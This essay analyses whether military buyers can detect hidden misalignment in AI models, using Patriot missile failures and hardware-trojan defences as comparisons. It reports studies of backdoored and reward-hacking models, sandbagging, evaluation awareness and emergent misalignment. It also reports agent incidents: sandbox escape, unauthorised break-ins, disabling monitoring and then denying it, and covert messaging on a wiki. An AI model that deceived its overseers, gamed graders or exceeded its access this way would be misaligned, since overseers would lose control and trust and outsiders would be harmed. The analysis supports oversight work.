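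Tools for looking inside the target helped less than the earlier audit might suggest. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. Even the best tool lost most of its advantage on models trained on example conversations when those models had also received the more effective of two kinds of training against confession.

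These success rates are higher than the 20% assumed for the drone search, but they wouldn't change the office's decision, because even a search certain to succeed would only break even. A weapons tester's chance of success could also be lower, since the tester wouldn't know that a hidden goal existed and might not get ten guesses. But the auditing agent was inexpensive, and a stronger one might do better.

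Some of the planted behaviours may also have been too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven. This result is encouraging for auditors, but it covers only behaviours that are easy to produce once someone knows the trigger.

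### Safety training that fixed only what resembled it

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) came closer to showing a goal arising by itself. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. This raised its score, which would have looked like progress to anyone monitoring it.

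The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. They then gave it safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent, using tools over many steps.

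An acceptance tester who questioned this model in a chat window would have passed it. The problem would have appeared when the buyer connected the model to tools, which is also when it becomes most useful to a headquarters. A tester could easily think of this condition, unlike the 2024 trigger. Testing the model on the kinds of task it would perform in service would have exposed the problem, if the model behaved the same way in those tests.

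### Models that recognise tests

Tests of recent language models give reasons to doubt that last condition. On some tests, the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, described the situation as a suspected test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. A model that produces such outputs might still behave identically in service, but testers can no longer assume so just because it behaves well in tests.

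Counting only the suspicions a model voices misses cases where it notices a test and doesn't mention it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects newer evidence from models' internal activity. Anthropic monitored this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that the model was aware of a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, in about 5% of sampled episodes. The signs appeared even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In the more recent Claude Fable 5, this unvoiced reasoning increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

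The 5% figure can't be compared with Sonnet's 80%, because the first measures silent awareness of a grader in training and the second measures suspicion voiced in tests. No single measure lets a buyer compare models across years. Højmark and colleagues also describe an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a tester who saw only the score would have noticed nothing odd.

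Experts can disagree about whether a model's good behaviour is real even after a close investigation. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a report on a hacking exercise involving Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Only the first explanation would justify giving a newer model more freedom.

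### Serving the grader instead of the developer

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research (an AI testing organisation) and OpenAI, found a way around part of this problem. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves just like a well-aligned model as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional documents claiming, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If f is a feature such as double quotation marks, the basic measure is

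gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't) − (rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. Because the beliefs came from training and not from the prompt, the model was less likely to recognise the conflict as a test.

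They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

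If the late checkpoint knew well that an acceptance tester preferred honesty, the tester might have seen a rate near the 9%. The same model could then behave very differently under a commander it believed valued results over honest reporting. But the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so an ordinary honesty test could have caught it. It would have been harder to see why the model behaved this way and how easily its behaviour would change.

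This is some of the best evidence that a hidden goal can develop without anyone deliberately training it into a model. The evidence comes from unreleased checkpoints and mostly from programming tasks, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. The effect also may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

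Researchers are now trying to predict which traits training will strengthen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its central idea is that selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success:

change in average trait ∝ Cov(trait, reward).

The researchers ran a small simulation with a fixed reward, varying how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive, although it was not part of the reward, and declined when the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no action showed it at the start. A programme office would see reward rising in the successful runs and would have no reason to check for other changes.

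Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model. This is a problem for a buyer who has learned from CoinRun to ask for varied training. Moving the coin around helps because it separates the coin from the end of the level, but a model that works out what each grader rewards would go to the coin wherever it was.

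### Narrow training and military data

Armed forces seldom want a general-purpose model unmodified, so they may fine-tune it on military documents or train it to refuse fewer requests. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can have much broader effects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen after the fact, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

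Betley and colleagues also made a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It was broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't use the trigger would have seen an ordinary assistant, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but here the researchers had trained the model to write insecure code, and its hostility was a side effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a defence ministry trying to reduce a model's refusals could accidentally produce one that deceives users and sabotages systems. This is plausible because training examples can teach a model what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, as well as how to do a task. If the examples reward concealment or disregard for harm, the model may carry those traits into its other work.

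Their own experiments suggest that the danger is real but avoidable. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Across seven training runs that showed the effect, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven.

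A military buyer could stop training early, but only if it measured misalignment during training. If it compared checkpoints by task performance alone, it would often choose the later, misaligned one. The usual demand for higher scores rarely has this effect.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives another reason for optimism. Training on bad advice in several subjects produced broad misalignment, but training on good advice in the same subjects did not. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the resulting misalignment. Military data need not resemble bad advice. A correct manual on treating a chest wound or planning an artillery barrage might teach the model that it is a competent professional, though examples in which the model deceives its own users would be more worrying.

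However, training that suppresses a behaviour does not always remove it. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to generalise it. The method cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in one model, but targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back, so testing without those prompts would make the method look successful.

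No published experiment appears to have trained a model on real military data and then tested it for emergent misalignment. The closest studies measured other things. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their tests, which covered combat arms, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) then altered this model to stop it refusing military requests, and reported refusal rates and task performance. Altering a model in this way is very close to Schreiber and Goldstein's example of the defence ministry.

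The missing experiment would take few resources. Researchers could test a military model on the existing misalignment questions before and after each round of training, and do the same with a copy trained on a similar amount of civilian data. EdgeRunner has about 20 billion parameters, well below the size at which training on insecure code had consistent effects, so finding no misalignment in it would not rule out misalignment in larger models. Relatively small models can still become misaligned, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 32-billion-parameter model that became misaligned about 42% of the time after training on medical data.

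The questions would also need care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates depend on the data, the model, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that damage to a model's general ability can look like misalignment. With military data, a judge might also mark an answer as violent when it is correct doctrine.

### How much carries over to real use

Many of these experiments are contrived, and a sceptic can reasonably say that a model given an obvious chance to misbehave may be playing along with a story. Evaluation awareness strengthens this objection, since a model that knows it is being tested might behave worse as well as better. Engineers still learn from contrived trials such as weapons-range tests and car crash tests, and these experiments are likewise good evidence that a behaviour is possible, though poor evidence of how often it will occur.

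The complaint that researchers plant the goals they later find applies fully to *Sleeper Agents* and AuditBench. It applies only partly to the reward-hacking experiment, where researchers supplied the cheating methods but not the sabotage. It hardly applies to o3, whose tendency to side with the grader grew during ordinary capability training. Planted goals are still useful for measuring auditors, because calculating a detection rate requires knowing what there was to detect. No experiment has settled whether planted goals are easier or harder to find than natural ones.

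Data from real use suggests serious misbehaviour is uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for the AI research organisation Transluce. In a public dataset, agents severely evaded monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. Examples included merging code without authorisation and falsely claiming a reviewer had approved it. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0% and 0.1%.

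The rule used for the drone's clean trials puts an upper limit of about 0.08% on the rate of severe monitor evasion in Transluce's 3,671 sessions. That is reassuring for people who use agents as Transluce does. But the public dataset had a much higher rate in ordinary programming work, so a figure from one group of users should not be assumed to apply to another, and still less to war. Most of the recorded behaviour resembled cutting corners more than pursuing a secret plan, but cutting corners would still be a problem for armed forces if it led software to exaggerate how many vehicles were ready to fight.

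Low rates of misalignment at the start of deployment may not last. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a model that was largely benign in testing might adopt a bad goal in response to a rare input, then pass it to other copies through shared files or messages. It cites a partial precedent in xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on social media. According to the article, a consistent hostile goal is quite unlikely in current models because they are unreliable and poor at long-term planning. If a model did acquire a goal this way, even a perfect acceptance test would have passed it, because the goal would not have existed during testing.

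### How far outsiders can rule misalignment out

A developer has more access to its own models than any defence buyer, so its case for their safety is a useful upper limit on what a buyer could establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model as very unlikely. For unknown misalignment that depends on context, which is closer to the drone's problem, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

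Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

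The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evaluators with more access might reach a firmer conclusion in either direction. Until then, limited capability is an uncomfortable basis for trusting a military system, because armed forces will usually replace a model with a more capable one as soon as they can.

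## Failures in service that testing had missed

Laboratory experiments can show that tests miss a fault in a system, but not how an army responds to such a fault. Systems that failed in use provide better evidence of that response. Investigators thoroughly documented two failures of the Patriot, an American air defence system.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not try to intercept the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

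Once the radar has detected an object, the computer predicts where the object will be next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer worked with 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, and a Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

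| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system can no longer track a Scud once its range gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

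The Patriot's designers had not expected anyone to run it for so long. They built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours in one place so that the enemy could not find it. In the Gulf, the army generally kept its batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes increased the shift in the range gate, which grows with running time and with the target's speed. In a four-hour trial the range gate would shift by only about 10%, and the system would still track its target. Thousands of four-hour trials could therefore miss a fault that one 24-hour trial would expose, for the same reason that 300 clean trials gave so little information about the radar-hunting drone.

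The army learned of the problem two weeks before the deaths at Dhahran. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. It quickly confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. But officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, so they thought the Israeli experience was atypical. They did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working, which would have taken only simple arithmetic. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an order to restart every few hours would have prevented the failure. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the deaths, because of delays in arranging wartime transport.

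American commanders could have collected the same kind of data themselves. They had access to portable recorders but declined to use them, fearing that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Their concern for reliability thus made it harder to find out whether the system was reliable. The army also had trouble measuring the Patriot's overall success. The Patriot's project manager said the system had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents behind the claim did not support it.

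After the war, the army ran an endurance test to check whether long run times caused any other difficulties. The army was looking beyond the known fault, but only under the condition that had already led to 28 deaths.

### Two friendly aircraft

By 2003, the military had spent $3 billion on the Patriot's missiles and tracking technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. During that year's invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

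But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, in what the Pentagon later called unintended engagements. On 22 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. US Central Command found that the Tornado's identification transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

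The Defense Science Board identified three broader shortfalls. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly. Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles.

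An invented example shows why that mismatch matters. Suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. In a heavy attack with 400 missiles and 4,000 friendly flights, it would raise about one false alarm for every 400 real ones, and a crew would be right to trust it. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about ten false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only that rate would not reveal the difference.

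Crews had already seen the identification problem in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". This counts against the claim that armed forces fix whatever endangers their own side. The board gave no explanation. One possibility is that the army bore only part of the loss, because it operated the Patriots while the people at risk flew for other services. The missile defence mission was also going well. On 9 April, after both shootdowns, the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency told senators that the Patriot's overall performance was "very good".

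Trench Art's newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that, in response to the deaths, the military barred crews from using fully automatic modes, told pilots to use a more reliable unencrypted identification signal, and received a promise from the army to fix the Patriots. The first two measures were quick because they only changed how people used the equipment, but repairing it took longer. When the board finished its work in June 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns, it still recommended that the military "find and fix" the identification problem, and it called for software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

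### General-purpose agents in 2026

Neither Patriot failure involved a trained model. One of the fullest public records of trained systems failing outside staged experiments comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, some of its models escaped the isolated computers on which it was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a page to disclose such incidents, which listed 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it.

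One of these agents breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another government agency, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, and staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister said it was not believed to have accessed personal information, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese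 reveals* (2026) reports. The government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases from October in which agents doing routine coding work weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then denied having done so. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. It was still developing tests for the tendency.

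When OpenAI's staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods, they saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Its persistence opened up more possible actions than the tests had allowed for. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

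In the Hugging Face case, the behaviour did appear in training and evaluation, but the people who could have stopped it did not recognise what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tasks. Training had reinforced similar cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not learn how significant they were. OpenAI also had monitors for misbehaviour but was not running them on these evaluations. It says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted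 its security team more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from investigating the incident.

Scores would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that if a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it will reward it and make it more likely to recur.

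OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, but an army that ran the same model with its own software and fewer restrictions could not assume it would get the lower rate.

It is also unclear how many of these agents had the wrong goal. The Medicare agent was collecting data on medical spending, as OpenAI had asked, and its fault may have been ignoring limits on how to collect it. It might instead have learned to pursue high scores by any means, which would have led to the same break-in. Outsiders know little about the causes. Three researchers studied the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*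 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Incentives before and after a failure

CNAS credits incidents like the two Patriot failures with driving decades of investment in testing. That fits a pattern in which the incentive to look for faults becomes strong only after a failure. The army ran its endurance test after Dhahran, and the military restricted automatic firing after the shootdowns. Testing was weak in other programmes too. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that Pentagon software programmes had tested against inaccurate models and had not tested whole systems working together.

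Repairs did not always come right after a failure, however. The Patriot office corrected its software before anyone died at Dhahran, because it had measurements from the field. The identification fault also produced plenty of evidence, yet it went unrepaired through many exercises. Evidence of a fault seems to have been necessary for action in these cases but not sufficient. It helped if the repair was cheap and the fault threatened the mission the office cared about most.

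OpenAI's response shows that one visible failure can prompt a wider search. It paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold at significant cost, and found the Medicare breach by reviewing old logs. The army did less after Dhahran, at least by GAO's account. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, and its reviewers were looking for actions that the logs had already recorded.

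Published incidents also give a biased sample. If a programme office finds a fault early and quietly repairs it, no accident or investigation report follows, so the public record makes armed forces look more careless than they are. Other faults never become known, which biases the record in the opposite direction. Even known incidents can stay private for a while. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents using a German wiki as a message board. The full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is still classified.

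The Patriot faults were easier for an army to detect and diagnose than latent misalignment would be. The Patriot had faults in its software, equipment and procedures, but it was not pursuing a wrong goal. GAO could check the army's account of Dhahran by reading the program's instructions and repeating the key calculations, which engineers cannot do with a large neural network. Both Patriot faults also left measurable signs before anyone died: a range gate that drifted further each hour, and misidentified aircraft in exercises. A latent goal might leave no such signs, and then even an office that responded to field data as quickly as the Patriot office did in February 1991 would get no warning.

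## Defence spending against tampered chips

A latent goal might never cause the kind of visible failure that prompted the army and OpenAI to look for more faults. A closer precedent would be a fault that passes every functional test and that armed forces paid to guard against before anyone had seen it do harm. The best candidate is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip that stays inactive until a trigger occurs. The Pentagon has funded defences against this threat since 2004.

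### A fault that waits for one number

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which is a circuit that detects a certain condition, and a payload, which is what the chip does when that condition occurs. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, gives a kill switch and leaked information as examples of payloads. Suppose a factory worker alters a missile's guidance chip so that it shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. The chip otherwise works as designed, so it passes every test that doesn't include that number.

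There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion every second would need centuries to get through them:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ per second ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

A year of non-stop testing would have only about a 1 in 585 chance of hitting the right 64-bit number. The attacker's job is much easier, because a circuit that recognises one fixed number of that length needs 63 two-input AND gates and some inverters, and a chip can easily contain a million gates.

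A tester who knew the number could expose the trojan in one trial, just as testers who knew about the allied radar could expose the drone's goal in ten trials. In war, the drone would fail even if no enemy knew about its goal, whereas the guidance chip would do no harm unless an enemy sent the number, because the chip would almost certainly never receive it by accident.

### Paying for a possibility

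The Pentagon began to worry about trojans because the chip industry was changing. Defence made up about 7% of the market for integrated circuits in the 1970s but only 1 or 2% by 2005, according to the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). A full-scale advanced factory cost nearly $3 billion, so many chip companies had stopped running their own and sent their designs to foundries, which make chips for other firms. Most advanced foundries were outside the United States.

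In October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. A Defense Science Board report in February 2005 warned that foreign manufacturing made it possible for trojans to appear in military chips, but it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. The report had stronger evidence for the risk of losing supplies, since a 1999 earthquake had shut every factory in Taiwan's main chip-making centre.

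The board concluded that neither extensive electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip. The Pentagon had already begun to control who made its chips through the Trusted Foundry program, which it started in 2004 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. They chose IBM, the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips they needed in a secure setting. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, a statement to Congress on behalf of GAO, explains that this trust comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. From 2006 the Pentagon also accredited other companies, whose buildings and staff needed security clearances. By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers including IBM, but industry officials told GAO that customers made little use of the others, mainly because those suppliers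 lacked IBM's technology.

The Pentagon's funding arrangements fit the earlier calculation that a programme office bears too little of the loss to pay for a search. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) recounts that Congress funded the foundry programme and central offices ran it. The government bought a fixed amount of IBM's manufacturing capacity in advance each year and lost whatever it didn't use, so individual weapon programmes could draw on capacity it had already paid for. Later, the Pentagon removed most of the choice through a standing instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.44* (2012), which required programmes to buy custom military chips from accredited suppliers. Programme managers therefore did not have to be persuaded that guarding against an invisible fault was worth the money.

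Meanwhile DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to make tampering detectable through a programme called TRUST, which it launched with contracts in late 2007, according to Defense Industry Daily. Engineers had no agreed way to measure how trustworthy a chip was, so DARPA scored each technique by its probability of detecting a change and its probability of raising a false alarm. Over three one-year phases, the teams had to examine more transistors in less time, with fewer missed changes and fewer false alarms. DARPA's *TRUST*, a page describing the programme, explains that the teams looked for any change from the intended circuit and did not have to identify it as a trojan.

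A successor programme, IRIS, covered malicious circuits as well as chips that might fail to meet their specifications. DARPA's *IRIS* page explains that most chips in military systems by then came from foreign foundries that the Pentagon could not regulate. Teams developing detection methods needed chips to practise on. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that the University of Southern California agreed to supply about ten test designs over three years. DARPA gave the university an $8.4 million contract for this kind of work in August 2012. The test designs had much the same purpose as the models with planted behaviours in AuditBench.

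In 2014 DARPA announced a third programme, SHIELD, to develop a tag a tenth of a millimetre square that manufacturers could put inside a chip's packaging. The tag would use encryption and sensors to show whether the chip was genuine. SHIELD is weaker evidence about hidden faults because it was mainly a response to a problem that was already common. Counterfeiters were recycling old chips and selling them as new, which DARPA (2014) called pervasive.

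### When the trusted supplier left

The Pentagon paid to guard against hidden trojans, but relying on one trusted company exposed it to a much more ordinary risk, the loss of that supplier. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip manufacturing to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and the transfer went through in July 2015. The Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon ten years earlier to plan its future chip supply before each source became an emergency. Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had not addressed alternatives when the board first raised the issue and now faced difficult decisions.

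The problem got worse in 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips with features smaller than 12 nanometres (smaller features generally mean faster chips). The Pentagon could then no longer get the most advanced chips through its trusted contracts. A Defense Science Board task force on supply chains judged that it would cost too much for the Pentagon to build its own factory, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*, and recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust.

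The Pentagon has since moved towards measured assurance, which means collecting evidence about a chip and its manufacture when no accredited supplier can make it. Department of Defense slides presented in 2022 describe trusted suppliers as the choice "when available" and quantified assurance as one of the alternatives. The department's revised *DoDI 5200.44* (2024) ties the level of assurance to how critical the system is and what the component does in it. In June 2025, *DoDI 5200.50* (2025) set up procedures for evidence-based assurance alongside the accredited suppliers. The evidence can include test results, security features and the use of best practices, according to ExecutiveGov.

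Jamison (2026) reports in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a set of practices for countering them in August 2026. The chip company Rambus notes that programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, so measured assurance has supplemented trust in suppliers without replacing it. In 2024, the National Academies had found that the Pentagon still lacked a comprehensive approach.

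In 2023 GlobalFoundries received a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion (I-Connect007, *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*). In 2024 Intel received $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for military use (Albon, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, 2024). Intel finished a separate Pentagon-backed prototype programme in July 2026 (Hsiao, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*, 2026). That same month the Pentagon's microelectronics office was seeking more American foundries under contracts worth up to $500 million (Jamison, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*, 2026).

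Most of this money buys chips and factory capacity that the Pentagon would need even if nobody tampered with chips, so not all of it should be counted as spending on trojans. A trusted factory also protects secret designs and maintains supplies in a crisis. TRUST, a three-year research programme, is the clearest example of spending to find a fault that testing misses.

### Photographing a chip

In 2023, Puschner and colleagues published one of the most thorough public tests of tampering detection. They had four chips of different generations and the design files used to manufacture them. They could not alter the finished chips, so one team made ten small changes to each file and the other team had to find the differences between the files and the chips. The second team did not know what or where the changes were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

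The searchers ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare thousands of images with the file, cell by cell. A cell is a small standard block of logic. Of the 3.4 million cells in the four chips, 40 no longer matched.

| Feature size | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
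| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

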